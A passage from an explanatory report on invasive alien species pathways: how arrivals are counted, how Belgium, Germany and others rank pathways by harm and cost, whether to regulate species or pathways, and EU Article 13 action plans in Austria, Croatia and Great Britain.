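In EU seas, new discoveries peaked at 31 species in 2016 and then declined. Outinen and colleagues can't say whether the decline is real. They searched for records until the end of 2024, so reporting delays would have to be severe to explain all of it, and EU shipping volumes had been roughly stable since 2008. But biologists found at least seven species new to the north-east Atlantic in Dutch waters in 2022 and 2023, compared with eight in the whole region over the previous four years.

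This delay matters for Target 6, which asks countries to halve the rate of introductions by 2030. A country could appear to be succeeding because nobody had yet found its newest arrivals, or because it had cut its search budget. To avoid this, it would need to report both its search effort and the number of species found.

### Counting species and counting arrivals

The records also vary in quality between countries. The register had draft checklists for 196 countries, but McGrannachan and colleagues could use only 101. They consider these geographically representative, but acknowledge that many countries lack the money or staff to monitor alien species. Their 18,746 dated events are about a fifth of the estimated 98,000 that the register covers. They also excluded 5,113 species with known pathways that lacked a reliable arrival date. Well-studied species in well-funded countries are therefore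 likely to be over-represented, which may favour conspicuous garden plants over soil fungi.

National borders affect the count too. If a shrub escapes from gardens in ten European countries, it counts as ten events, whereas the same shrub escaping in ten American states counts as one. Saul and colleagues avoid this by counting species, so the shrub would count only once. But their method gives a plant that escaped in one country the same weight as one that escaped in fifty. They also count each species under every pathway it has used, so the shares can add up to more than 100 per cent.

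Neither method measures propagule pressure. Suppose a nursery imports a plant once and it escapes, while ships bring larvae of one mussel species to the same country every week for ten years. The plant and the mussel each count as one event. If the mussel later arrives on imported oysters as well, the total doesn't change, because the country already has the species. Yet the repeated arrivals make the mussel more likely to establish, and stopping them might require controls on both ships and oysters.

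First records show which pathways have brought the widest variety of species, but not which are busiest today. To find that out, a government would have to sample the organisms in ballast tanks, plant shipments and containers, and combine the results with traffic figures. It would also need evidence on harm, such as the costs that *Introduction pathways of economically costly invasive alien species* compares across the CBD categories.

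## How are pathways ranked by risk?

Escape brings the most species to new countries, but a pathway's risk also depends on how much harm those species do. A pathway that brings hundreds of harmless garden plants may matter less than one that brings a few tree-killing beetles. A government also has to consider how well it can control each pathway, because spending money on one that nobody can control achieves little.

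### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, pathway A brings 200 alien species into a country, of which 10 per cent establish, and 5 per cent of those do harm. Pathway B brings 20 species, of which 50 per cent establish, and 40 per cent of those do harm.

| | Pathway A | Pathway B |
|---|---|---|
| Species that arrive | 200 | 20 |
| Species that establish | 20 | 10 |
| Species that do harm | 1 | 4 |
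| Share that a control measure could stop | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful species averted | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Pathway A brings in ten times as many species as pathway B, but B ranks first by harm because it brings in four harmful species and A brings in only one. If a control measure could stop 90 per cent of the species arriving along A but only 10 per cent of those arriving along B, acting on A would avert more harm, at 0.9 harmful species compared with 0.4 for B.

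Cost can reverse the order again. If the measure for A costs €3 million and the measure for B costs €1 million, the first averts 0.3 harmful species per million euros and the second averts 0.4.

The example treats all harmful species as equally bad, although one species, such as the brown tree snake, can do more damage than a dozen minor weeds. It also assumes that stopping 90 per cent of arrivals keeps out 90 per cent of species, but a species that arrives every week may still establish from the few individuals that get through.

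### The CBD's criteria

The Convention on Biological Diversity stated in its October 2014 analysis that ranking pathways "goes well beyond" finding the most frequent ones. Its criteria cover both the harm a pathway causes and the chance of reducing it.

| Criterion | What an assessor needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Link to invasion | Can the assessor trace a chain of causes from the pathway to invasions in the region? |
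| Survival along the route | How many invasive species and individuals travel this way, and how many survive? |
| Trend | Is the risk growing, or shifting to other regions or kinds of organism? Are new pathways emerging? |
| Size of impact | Do the species that arrive do major or minor harm? |
| Means of mitigation | What measures exist, and how could a government carry them out? |
| Feasibility and cost | Can managers control the pathway, and how likely is success for a given sum? |
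| Social preference | What do people want or accept? |

The analysis also includes identifying the key locations for action. If most infested plants enter through one port, for example, a government may be able to reduce the risk without inspecting plants everywhere.

Calculating a pathway's risk in full would require much more data than governments have. Essl and colleagues list ten variables that an ideal risk score would include. For beetles in imported maples, an assessor would need to know how often the beetles infest the trees, how many trees arrive and how often, and how many larvae survive the journey. The season of arrival and the local climate would affect whether the survivors could establish. The remaining variables are how easily inspectors can find the larvae, how well treatments work, how widely shops distribute the trees, and how likely the beetles are to reach suitable woodland.

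Researchers know these values for very few species, so they mostly use substitutes such as the volume of imported nursery plants or the area planted. These substitutes indicate propagule pressure but not harm. A ranking based on them alone would again put the busiest pathway first.

### Do some pathways bring more harmful species?

In *Troubling travellers* (2017), Pergl, Pyšek and colleagues tested whether ecologically harmful species tend to arrive by particular pathways. They compared alien plants, mammals, freshwater fish and land invertebrates that had established in Europe. Plants that arrived by release, corridor or unaided spread were more likely to cause ecological harm than plants that arrived as contaminants. Among the animals, they found no clear difference in harm between pathways.

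The result for animals partly supports using the simple count. If animals are about equally likely to do harm whichever pathway they arrive by, the busiest pathway will also bring the largest number of harmful animals. The invented example assumes that harm rates differ greatly between pathways, but there is little evidence that they do for ecological harm by animals in Europe.

The same study found that species with several pathways were more likely to do ecological harm, regardless of the type of organism. idw, a German science news service, reports a similar result from the linked databases of Saul and colleagues. The most harmful species had an especially large number of pathways, and people had often introduced them both intentionally and unintentionally.

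One likely reason is propagule pressure, since a species with several pathways has more chances to arrive. Another possibility is that researchers study harmful species more closely and so discover more of their pathways, in which case the extra pathways would not be causing the harm.

Species that arrive by several pathways also complicate the ranking. Suppose a harmful crayfish arrives through aquarium owners, anglers and the live food trade. If an assessor counts its full harm under each pathway, the ranking will overstate how much harm a government could prevent by closing just one.

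### Which pathways cost the most money?

Ranking pathways by monetary cost gives a different order. InvaCost, a global database of the costs of invasions, records both damage and spending on control. A team of ecologists and economists took its figures for 1970 to 2020 and kept only costs that were actually incurred, came from reliable sources and belonged to a single species. This left 606 species, and they found pathways for 478 of them. The table shows costs by main pathway in 2017 US dollars, with species that have two main pathways listed under both.

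| Category | Species | Total cost | Average yearly cost per species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowaway | 113 | $144.9 billion | $89.4 million |
| Contaminant | 159 | $99.3 billion | $158.0 million |
| Escape | 243 | $87.4 billion | $25.4 million |
| Release | 121 | $64.2 billion | $16.4 million |

Escape has the most species here too, but ranks third by cost. Stowaways cost the most in total, while contaminants cost the most per species. Corridors ($0.04 billion) and unaided spread ($2.2 billion) have low totals, partly because they were the main pathway for only 18 species.

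The table's totals for escape and release are uncertain because the same analysis elsewhere gives a total of $48 billion for all intentional introductions, which is less than the table gives for escapes alone. Unintentional introductions cost more in both sets of figures, with a total of $207 billion in the second.

Missing pathway data probably don't explain the result. The team assigned pathways at random to the 128 species without one, using the proportions typical of each kind of organism, and repeated this 200 times. Stowaways and contaminants still cost the most.

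Insects account for about four fifths of the costs of both stowaways and contaminants, and packing material alone accounts for $83 billion. A government that equated stowaways with ships and spent its whole budget on ballast water would therefore miss the sources of much of the recorded cost.

Monetary costs also cover only part of the harm. A forestry company can add up the timber it lost to beetles, but the extinction of the Guam flycatcher has no market price. People may also tolerate attractive species they introduced on purpose, and so spend less on controlling them and report less damage. The team warned governments against cutting spending on pathways with lower recorded costs.

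Species with more pathways did not cost more; the correlation between number of pathways and cost was almost zero (−0.025). This need not contradict *Troubling travellers*, which examined whether a species did ecological harm at all. InvaCost contains only species that have already cost money, so it can't show whether having several pathways makes a species more likely to become harmful.

### Belgium's scoring method

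Belgium and Germany both published national rankings in 2018, because EU law requires member states to rank accidental pathways. Gosse, Reniers and colleagues (2018), in *Pathways of Unintentional Introduction and Spread of IAS of Union Concern*, scored Belgium's pathways for the 49 invasive species then on the EU list:

1. They listed the pathways of each species under the CBD scheme, and experts checked which ones were relevant to Belgium. They left out releases as intentional, but counted dumped pets and garden plants as escapes.
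2. They gave each species a harm score from 4 to 12, based on how well it disperses, whether it colonises natural habitats, how much it harms native species and how much it alters ecosystems. Expert panels had already scored 28 of the species.
3. They scored how often each species used each pathway: 0.33 for rarely or possibly never, 0.66 for regularly and 1 for commonly.
4. They divided the harm score by 10 and multiplied it by the frequency score.
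5. They added up the results for all the species on each pathway.

For example, two species on the list, parthenium weed (harm score 6) and the Asian hornet (harm score 12), can arrive as contaminants of food. If both rarely arrive this way, the pathway's score is (0.6 × 0.33) + (1.2 × 0.33), or 0.59, which matches the published figure.

The written formula also includes the species' chance of establishing in Belgium, scored from 1 to 5. The published scores don't seem to include it as a separate multiplier, since the food score would then be much higher. The assessors may have accounted for it when they set the harm scores.

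The table shows the seven pathways with the highest scores, out of 23 that at least one listed species used.

| Pathway | Number of species | Rank by species | Score | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dispersal | 40 | 1 | 35.4 | 1 |
| Pets, aquarium and terrarium species | 31 | 2 | 24.0 | 2 |
| Ornamental plants outside horticulture | 18 | Joint 4 | 16.6 | 3 |
| Angling and fishing equipment | 16 | 6 | 12.5 | 4 |
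| Botanical gardens, zoos and aquariums | 19 | 3 | 12.3 | 5 |
| Soil and other habitat material | 18 | Joint 4 | 10.7 | 6 |
| Hitchhikers on ships and boats | 11 | 9 | 10.4 | 7 |

Ranking the pathways by score instead of by number of species moves none of the top twelve more than two places. This is mostly because the EU lists only species that it already considers harmful. Of the 49 species, 45 have harm scores between 9 and 12, so harm scores do little to distinguish the pathways.

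Frequency has much more influence, because a species that commonly uses a pathway adds three times as much to the score as one that rarely does. Frequency is also the part of the score with the weakest evidence. Belgium had no usable data on organisms intercepted by inspectors, so the assessors judged frequency from published cases, observations and expert opinion.

### Uncertainty in the Belgian scores

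The Belgian assessors rated their confidence in each frequency score as high, medium or low, but did not include the rating in the ranking. They left it for officials to consider afterwards.

Uncertainty still affected the scores in two ways. If the literature mentioned a pathway but the assessors could not confirm that it mattered in Belgium, they cautiously scored it 0.33 instead of zero to keep it in the analysis. But they also entered 0.33 when their confidence was low and they could not choose between the three frequencies, and this can make a poorly studied pathway look safer than it is.

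A range would show how much this matters. If both food contaminants turned out to be common arrivals, their pathway's score would rise from 0.59 to 1.8, moving it from joint last to 16th place, which is still too low to make it a priority. The same kind of change could lift a pathway with many species, such as habitat material, above pathways that now rank well ahead of it. Essl and colleagues recommend that assessors estimate the uncertainty whenever they assign a species to a pathway, and a ranking could carry those estimates through to the final scores.

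### From a ranking to a choice

Natural dispersal ranked first by a wide margin, partly because the Belgian analysis combined first arrivals with later spread. Yet none of the three action plans Belgium chose in 2018 deals with it directly. They cover privately owned pets and plants, freshwater recreation, and the movement of sediment. Together they address nine of the top twelve pathways and are relevant to 46 of the 49 species.

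This fits the CBD's distinction between how much harm a pathway does and how well a government can control it. For example, a campaign can persuade anglers to clean their nets, but it can't stop a plant from drifting downstream. Gosse and colleagues describe their scores as only the first step, before a judgement about which pathways are manageable. Officials made that judgement without a formula. They also considered socio-economic factors and had to account for Belgium's division of powers, under which the federal government controls imports and the regions control internal trade and the management of invasive species.

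Belgium has repeated the exercise as the EU list has grown. *Pathways of unintentional introduction and spread of 88 invasive alien species* (Jacobs and Reniers, 2023) found the same top twelve pathways, and none had moved more than two places. Three pathways were new to the ranking, but they mattered only for four species of ant and two other newly listed species. The National Scientific Secretariat on Invasive Alien Species' *Summary table on Pathways of unintentional introduction and spread* (2026) extends the scoring to 114 species and compares the results with those for the three earlier lists.

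Because the results are stable, Belgium doesn't have to rewrite its plans whenever the EU lists more species. Their stability is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because each update used much the same method and the same official list.

### Germany's wider set of species

A German study, *Analyse und Priorisierung der Pfade nicht vorsätzlicher Einbringung und Ausbreitung* (Rabitsch, Heger and colleagues, 2018), relied less on the EU list. It covered the 37 species on the first version of the list and 93 others that Germany's nature conservation agency classed as invasive. The researchers pointed out that Europe has about 12,000 alien species, of which perhaps 10 per cent are invasive, so 37 species could give a distorted picture. Marine species were especially scarce on the list.

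The German scheme records pathways separately for three stages: how a species entered Germany, how it got into the wild and how it spread. A garden plant might be imported for horticulture, escape into the wild and then spread unaided. The Belgian method puts all of a species' pathways into one list, which makes it harder to see whether a control would prevent the first arrival or only slow the spread. The German scheme also has a category for unknown pathways, which shows where evidence is missing.

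*Prioritäre Pfade der nicht vorsätzlichen Einbringung und Ausbreitung*, a 2017 conference presentation by Heger, Jeschke and colleagues, proposed ranking pathways by counting the species on each one at each of the three stages and adding the counts. A species that uses the same pathway at two stages therefore counts twice. The proposal has no separate score for harm, which affects the ranking only through the choice of species to count. Harm scores changed Belgium's order very little, which suggests that leaving them out has little effect.

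The German team repeated the analysis with the 93 other species and concluded that the 37 EU-listed ones were not representative. Heger and colleagues asked whether countries should rank pathways using all species instead. This would suit the aim of prevention, since the next invader may not be on any list yet, and a country might not have to change its controls each time the EU added species.

### Do different methods give different answers?

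Rabitsch and colleagues name pets, ornamental plants and contaminated soil among Germany's important pathways, and all three are in Belgium's top six. But the German list also includes canals, ballast water and growth on ships' hulls. In Belgium, ballast water ranked 19th out of 23, and the other two scored zero because none of the 49 species used them there.

Geography may explain part of this difference, but the choice of species probably explains more. Gosse and colleagues acknowledge that marine pathways scored low because the EU list contained no marine species, and that the low scores don't make those pathways unimportant. Outinen and colleagues attribute about half of the alien species in EU seas to stowaways.

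The gap is even larger for wooden and other organic packing material, which had the highest total cost of any accidental subcategory in the InvaCost analysis but scored zero in Belgium. The global costs come largely from insects, and the only insect among Belgium's 49 species was the Asian hornet. Separate EU plant health rules cover many wood-boring pests, so Belgium was not necessarily neglecting them, but anyone who read the ranking as a guide to all invasions would conclude that packing material was safe.

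The choice of species and the measure of harm can therefore affect which pathways rank highest much more than the details of the formula do. A government could test this by ranking its pathways several times, with and without unlisted species, and by ecological harm as well as cost. It could act first on pathways that stay near the top each time. For a pathway such as wooden packaging, which moves from first to last, officials would have to decide which species and kinds of harm the ranking should cover.

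## Should regulation target pathways or species?

A species-based rule applies to named organisms, for example by banning the sale of Japanese knotweed. A pathway-based rule applies to everything that arrives in a particular way, for example by requiring all ships to treat their ballast water. Species-based rules mostly suit organisms that people import on purpose, and pathway-based rules suit those that arrive by accident. This conclusion is based mainly on practical reasoning and a few case studies, because researchers have rarely measured the effects of either kind of rule.

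### The case for naming species

People can easily check whether a rule about a named species applies to them. A shop can look up whether it may sell a particular crayfish, and an inspector who finds one in a tank only has to identify it. The EU list of invasive species gives customs officers the trade codes for live specimens and, for many species, for seeds or fertilised eggs. Such rules are also proportionate, because traders can still sell species that aren't listed.

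A government can adjust the rule to each species. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1422* (2025) added 26 species to the list but delayed the bans on two of them until August 2027. Several countries farm American mink for fur and needed time to apply for permits. The North American beaver is hard to manage where the similar-looking native beaver also lives, so countries needed time to adapt their methods and laws.

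Rules aimed at one pest can also reduce accidental arrivals. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, has modelled the effect of removing such rules. *Pest risk assessment of Radopholus similis for the EU territory* estimates that lifting the rules against this root-feeding worm would double or triple the number of infested consignments on the routes they cover. *Pest risk assessment of Diaporthe vaccinii for the EU territory* estimates that a fungus of blueberry and cranberry plants establishes on about 10 plants a year under present rules, compared with 166 without them and 0.2 under stricter ones. These estimates are very uncertain. For the fungus, the model's upper limit under present rules is 556 plants.

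### What a species list leaves out

The EU list now contains 114 species (49 plants and 65 animals), according to BAES's *Further update of the list of invasive alien species* (2025), a notice from Austria's food safety office. Essl and colleagues report more than 12,000 alien species in the European inventory, so the list is equivalent to less than 1 per cent of that total.

Comparing the main EU list with all alien species understates the list's coverage. If about 10 per cent of alien species are invasive, as Rabitsch and colleagues suggested, the list is equal in number to roughly a tenth of the invasive ones. Plant pests also have a separate EU list of about 460 species. But the main list has grown by only about nine species a year since 2016, when it had 37.

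A longer list of known invaders would still omit species that nobody has recognised as a threat. *Alien insect dispersal mediated by the global movement of commodities* analysed 1.9 million border interceptions from Europe and five countries elsewhere and counted 8,939 insect species. No agency could assess all of these quickly, and inspectors will have missed others.

Europe greatly increased its imports of box plants from China, but assessors analysed the risk of the box tree moth only after it had arrived and become invasive. The moth has since devastated box trees in gardens and in the wild. *Sentinel nurseries to assess the phytosanitary risks from insect pests* (Kenis, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that most pests recently introduced on live plants had not been on quarantine lists beforehand, so port inspectors were not looking for them.

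Governments can list some pests without waiting for an outbreak. Outbreaks prompted 15 of the 18 emergency measures the EU took against plant pests from 2000 to 2018, but only 2 of the 12 it took from 2019 to 2022 (Potting, 2025, *The evolution of plant health and pest risk assessment in the EU*). Most of the later measures followed border interceptions or alerts about a pest. This approach is faster, but it still requires someone to notice the pest before governments can act.

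McGrannachan and colleagues note that many countries regulate ornamental plants with either a blacklist of banned species or a whitelist of permitted ones. A whitelist keeps out any plant that nobody has assessed. This removes the main weakness of species-based rules for deliberate imports, but it also blocks harmless plants until someone assesses them. A whitelist does little about accidental arrivals, such as a beetle hidden in a tree trunk.

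### The case for covering a whole pathway

The Great Lakes provide the best evidence that regulating a whole pathway can work if the rule covers every ship. Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022), in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion*, attribute 65 per cent of invasions there since 1959 to ballast water. A 1993 rule on exchanging ballast water at sea failed to stop them because it did not apply to all ships. Canada in 2006 and the United States in 2008 required all ocean-going ships to flush their tanks with seawater, and inspectors checked every ship. Flushing with seawater can kill many freshwater species at once.

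The Conversation's *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species* gives the number of new invaders that researchers detected in three 13-year periods:

| Period | Ballast rules | New invaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | None | 19 |
| 1994–2006 | Partial | 26 |
| 2007–2019 | Strict | 4 |

The number of arriving species fell 85 per cent, from 26 to 4. Researchers may yet find more species that arrived in the last period, and McGill University acknowledges that other factors could have contributed to the drop. Still, the drop is large and followed the extension of the rule to all ships.

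The EU has applied a similar idea to live plants. According to the European Commission's *About the EU plant health rules*, the EU has provisionally banned imports of "high-risk plants" since December 2019, pending a full risk assessment. The ban covers 45 groups of plants, mostly whole genera such as maples, oaks and pines. It reverses the EU's usual approach, which allows plant imports unless there is evidence of a risk.

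EFSA then assesses each plant from each exporting country. Potting reports that the assessors began with 12,274 pest species known to live on these plants. They excluded any pest that was absent from the exporting country, was already present in the EU, would not travel with the plants, or lacked evidence of impact. This left 152 relevant pests, of which 86 were not regulated in the EU, so a check against the existing list would have missed more than half.

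### The costs and gaps of pathway rules

Most trade on a risky pathway is harmless. According to Potting's figures, inspectors intercepted harmful organisms 2,947 times in an estimated 1.2 million consignments entering the EU, or about 0.25 per cent. Inspectors miss some pests, so the true share is higher. But requiring treatment of every consignment would mean treating about 400 for each one in which inspectors now find a pest.

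Governments can reduce this burden by targeting particular goods from particular countries, as Europe did with Chinese maples. *The fruit and vegetable import pathway for potential invasive pest arrivals* (Lichtenberg and Olson, 2018) estimated the risk for 2,240 combinations of product and country in US trade. The average chance that a shipment carried a potential pest was about 3 per cent, but it was two to ten times higher for some products, especially herbs. Stricter rules for herbs would not affect most fruit and vegetable imports.

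However, trade patterns change quickly. Dutch records for 2024 show imports of living plants in 2,915 combinations of genus and country, 804 of which were absent the year before. The new combinations made up only 1 per cent of the volume, so holding them back until assessors had checked them would disrupt little trade. But it would create hundreds of assessments a year, mostly for plants that traders soon stop importing. A government could save work by assessing a plant only when someone wants to import it regularly.

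A pathway rule can also miss a dangerous species that arrives by a minor route. Liebhold, Brockerhoff and colleagues estimate that nearly 70 per cent of the damaging forest insects and pathogens established in the United States between 1860 and 2006 came on live plants, so a regulator might reasonably start there. But Essl and colleagues point out that a few wood-boring insects brought to North America in wood, especially wooden packaging, do more damage to woody plants than the more numerous sap feeders and leaf eaters that typically come on live plants. Rules for live plants would not have stopped borers in packaging, while a rule against a named borer could cover every material that might carry it.

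In practice, such a rule may not cover every route either. In EFSA's model of the root-feeding worm, about ten times as many plants enter by unregulated routes as by regulated ones. Strict rules against the worm would cut infested consignments by about 80 per cent on one of the two unregulated routes and 95 per cent on the other.

Some pathway rules also depend on knowing the species. Assessors of imported maples, for example, have to list the pests that maples might carry, whereas the Great Lakes rule needs no such list because flushing acts on whatever is in the tank. When the United States was planning its own holding category for suspect plants, The Nature Conservancy's *An Ounce of Prevention* criticised the plan because officials would assume that imports were safe until a short assessment identified a specific insect or disease.

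Kenis and colleagues tested how complete such pest lists are. They planted five commonly exported species of tree and shrub at two sites in China, with 100 young plants of each species at each site, left them untreated and recorded their insects for two years. Of the 92 pairings of a host plant with an insect they could identify to species, 89 per cent had not appeared in an earlier literature search. Some of the insects would be unlikely to reach Europe, for example because they live on leaves and exporters ship the trees leafless in winter. More than 80 per cent of the pests reported in the literature did not appear in the plantings, so Kenis and colleagues recommend using both plantings and literature searches.

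### Species, pathways and sites together

Aichi Target 9 mentioned only species and pathways, but in 2016 a group of ecologists proposed setting priorities among sites as well. A site can deserve priority because invaders are likely to reach it and establish there, as in a busy harbour, because they would do severe damage, as on an island with rare birds, or for both reasons, as on some riverbanks.

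Assessors first rank species, pathways and sites separately. They rank species by harm, pathways by how many invasive species they bring or how harmful those species are, and sites by exposure and vulnerability. They then look for combinations of the three that deserve action even if one part ranks low by itself. For example, an ornamental shrub may do little harm in most cities but spread easily from gardens into a nearby nature reserve. A local planting ban could protect the reserve without ending sales across the country.

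On Barrow Island, off north-western Australia, managers wanted to keep alien invertebrates out during an industrial development. Experts mapped the risks and gave priority to the workers' camp, the airstrip and the barge landing. Surveillance at these places can detect unlisted species that arrived by unmonitored routes.

The approach needs more information than many countries have. The ecologists examined 170 national reports to the CBD. In 15 per cent of them, countries admitted they lacked the information or capacity to report adequately on invasions. In 43 per cent, species names were wrong, inconsistent or ambiguous, or native species were listed as alien invaders. There was no common method for ranking sites, and few people had tried to combine all three rankings. According to the proposal, combining them should make spending more efficient, but it includes no test of this.

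### How good is the evidence?

No published study appears to compare lists of named pests with rules for whole classes of live plants under otherwise similar conditions. The EU's high-risk plant rule would be a natural test, but Potting reports the findings of assessments made under the rule and doesn't measure whether fewer pests have established as a result of it.

New Zealand offers a partial comparison. *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens* (Sikes, Bufford and colleagues, 2018) traced 466 fungal pathogens first found on economically important plants there between 1881 and 2012, allowing for changes in how much biologists searched. From about the 1960s and 1970s, new arrivals on crops and pasture plants fell even though imports grew. Most of these plants enter as seed, and the country had strengthened its quarantine service and joined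 an international seed certification scheme in 1967. Arrivals on forestry and fruit trees, where controls were weaker, continued to rise.

This supports controls on the seed pathway. But quarantine for imported live plants, introduced in the 1990s, produced no visible drop in pathogen arrivals on trees. Sikes and colleagues suggest that untreated wooden packaging may have kept bringing in tree pathogens, in which case the quarantine could have reduced arrivals through live plants without reducing the total.

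MacLachlan, Liebhold and colleagues (2021) found in *Hidden patterns of insect establishment risk* that establishments of plant pests in North America rose after plant imports expanded early in the twentieth century, but not when imports accelerated later. Better controls or a shrinking supply of insects that had not already arrived could explain this.

*Gaps in Border Controls Are Related to Quarantine Alien Insect Invasions* compared 28 European countries. Those that intercepted more insects for a given volume of trade tended to have fewer established alien insects, even after allowing for latitude, area and altitude. This suggests that inspections help, whether inspectors are enforcing rules about pathways or species.

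Essl and colleagues explain that clearer results are rare because governments often have no record of arrivals before a rule began, and because they introduce rules gradually while trade keeps growing. Inspectors also tend to search suspicious shipments and may not record the clean ones, so a rise in interceptions could mean only that they searched more. A better test would sample shipments at random for several years before and after a new rule, and record every result. If a government phased in a class-wide rule for some plants while others stayed under a pest list, it could compare the two approaches directly.

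### When each approach works better

| Situation | Better starting point |
|---|---|
| People import the organism on purpose | Species |
| Organisms arrive hidden in goods or transport | Pathway |
| Assessors already know which species is dangerous, and it uses several routes | Species |
| Many unknown species share a carrier, and one treatment works on most of them | Pathway |
| Only a few goods or origins are risky | A pathway rule limited to those goods or origins |
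| A vulnerable place faces threats that national rules don't stop | Site, with local controls on species and pathways |

The two approaches often apply to the same shipment. For a potted maple, a government can decide whether to allow the species and separately set rules on how nurseries grow, treat and inspect the plants to keep out hidden insects and fungi. *Threats from new and emerging plant pests* (2026), an EPRS study for the European Parliament, finds that the EU's lists work well against known pests, especially once they have been detected, and recommends adding stronger pathway-based controls for unknown ones.

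## What does EU law require for priority pathways, and what have states done?

The EU's 2014 regulation relies mainly on a list of banned species, but it also requires member states to deal with the pathways those species use. Every member state now has an action plan for this, although most missed the deadline, some by years. No published evaluation appears to show that any of these plans has reduced introductions.

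### The steps in Article 13

The duty comes from Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2014). The Commission adopted the first EU list on 13 July 2016, and the deadlines run from that date:

1. Analyse the pathways within 18 months, by January 2018. The analysis covers how listed species arrive and spread unintentionally, at least in the state's own territory and marine waters.
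2. Choose priority pathways by the same deadline. A pathway can qualify because of the number of species it brings or the damage they could do.
3. Adopt and carry out one or more action plans within three years, by July 2019. A plan needs a timetable and a description of its measures, which can include voluntary actions and codes of good practice.
4. Send the plans to the Commission "without delay".
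5. Review the plans at least every six years and send them again. A state that met the 2019 deadline therefore had to finish its review by mid-2025.

The plans must include measures to raise awareness, to keep goods, vehicles and equipment free of listed species, and to ensure appropriate border checks. States must base these measures on an analysis of costs and benefits, let the public take part early in the drafting, and coordinate with their neighbours. But Article 13 sets no formula for ranking pathways, no minimum budget and no target for reducing arrivals. A state can comply by carrying out its plan even if just as many species keep arriving.

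According to the European Commission's *Review of the application of Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2021), the deadlines also run from each update of the list. On that reading, the summer 2025 update gives states until early 2027 to revise their analysis and until summer 2028 to have plans that reflect it.

Article 13 covers only species on the EU list. For example, if no listed species travels in ballast water, Article 13 does not require a state to address ballast water, however many other species arrive that way. Some states have added unlisted species to their analysis, which the European Commission took as a sign that they found the list too limited for ranking pathways.

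### What counts as unintentional?

Article 13 covers only unintentional introduction and spread. If someone deliberately imports, sells or releases a listed species, the regulation's bans and permits apply instead. The regulation doesn't define "unintentional", so each state has to decide how to treat cases such as an owner leaving a pet turtle in a pond.

Under the CBD scheme, the turtle is an escape, whatever its owner intended. A state that follows this rule and treats escapes as unintentional has to include discarded pets in its pathway analysis and, if they turn out to be a priority, have a plan for them. A state that looks at what the owner did could call the same event a deliberate release that broke the ban, and its main duty would then be to set and apply penalties. The owner's act is illegal under either label, so the choice affects only what the state has to do.

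For pets, another rule partly closes this gap. People who already had a listed animal as a pet when the EU banned it may keep it until it dies, as long as it can't breed or escape. Authorities must take reasonable steps to inform these owners about the risks, whether or not a pathway plan covers pets.

This transitional rule covers only companion animals, so the label matters more for garden plants. A gardener who tips cuttings of a listed pondweed beside a stream does so on purpose, but probably doesn't intend the weed to grow there. The regulation requires states to prevent unintentional introductions "including, where applicable, by gross negligence", which suggests that careless dumping can count as unintentional. It therefore seems more sensible to include garden waste in the pathway analysis.

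Most states seem to have read the word broadly. In the Commission's review, 13 states had made pets and aquarium species a priority, more than for any other pathway, and 11 had chosen horticulture. Several also listed pathways that are deliberate by definition. Six chose the stocking of wild waters with fish, and four chose the release of plants or animals to "improve" the landscape.

A broad reading has a practical advantage because when the EU bans a popular species, traders often replace it with a similar one that is still legal. The Commission reports that other turtles replaced the pond slider in pet shops, and that water lettuce replaced water hyacinth in garden centres. A campaign against dumping pets covers the replacement turtles as well as the banned one.

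### Plans in Austria, Croatia and Great Britain

Varga and Rausch (2024), in *Assessment of Action Plans for Priority Pathways of Invasive Alien Species*, compared the plans of six countries in Central and Eastern Europe. Slovenia chose 3 priority pathways, Hungary 6, Romania 11, and Austria, Croatia and Slovakia 17 each. The table compares two of these countries with Great Britain, which kept Article 13 in its own law after leaving the EU.

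| | Austria | Croatia | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | One plan for 12 groups of pathways | One plan for transport and one for natural spread | Five plans for six pathways |
| Priority pathways | 17 subcategories, including pets, ornamental plants, fishing equipment, soil and waterways | 16 subcategories of contaminant and stowaway, plus natural spread | Pets, zoos and aquaria, angling, recreational boating, escaped garden plants, and species that travel on ornamental plants |
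| Species considered | 66 on the EU list, 28 of them present in Austria | 241, including 49 on the EU list | All established non-native species, as well as listed ones |
| Who acts | Authorities, pet owners, shops and anglers | Sectors such as forestry, transport, water management and fishing | Government, public agencies, businesses, charities, clubs and individuals |

Austria's plan contains several measures for when an owner wants to get rid of an animal. Shops can volunteer to take back unwanted pets, and owners of listed animals can have them individually marked. Anglers can make extra checks and report any listed species they find. Two measures apply across pathways, including monitoring online sales.

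Austria was also the only one of the six countries to consider costs and benefits explicitly when choosing measures. It had no established method, so experts rated each measure's cost and benefit as high, medium or low. The plan recommends starting promptly on measures with low costs and high benefits. Croatia, Hungary and Slovenia met the requirement only in part, and Slovakia and Romania did not meet it at all. Austria's plan has an indicator for each measure but no financial planning, so it is unclear who would pay for the measures.

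Croatia's plans include financial planning and divide activities into three classes. Those in the top class must continue throughout the plan, while those in the bottom class can wait until staff have time and money. One measure is to write protocols for detecting and managing species that have not yet reached Croatia but could arrive as contaminants. Officials are to complete half the protocols in the first four years and the rest in the next four.

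Croatia's two plans leave out escapes, although the other five countries all made pets a priority. This is consistent with a narrow reading of "unintentional", under which Article 13 does not cover species that people import on purpose. If Croatia reads it this way, owners of unwanted turtles there face the same ban as owners in Austria, but Croatia has no pathway plan to give them somewhere else to take the animals.

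Other differences between the countries are smaller than they look. Only Hungary, of the six, prioritised horticulture, but Varga and Rausch found that the others had put the same plants under "ornamental purpose other than horticulture". This distinction also troubled the EASIN experts. Austria did not choose natural spread because it had assigned the species concerned to other pathways. Differences in labelling probably also explain some of the variety in the Commission's review, in which states had chosen 36 different priority pathways between them.

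Great Britain's version of Article 13, *Action plans on the pathways of invasive alien species*, replaces the EU list with a list of "species of special concern" and counts the deadlines from the end of the Brexit transition period on 31 December 2020. The analysis was due by mid-2022 and the plans by the end of 2023.

The British analysis went well beyond listed species. According to Defra, the analysis identified 36 pathways, seven of them key priorities. The five plans cover all of these priorities except ballast water, which already has its own international treaty. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, boating and angling became priorities because several highly invasive aquatic species, including the killer shrimp and the quagga mussel, had recently arrived.

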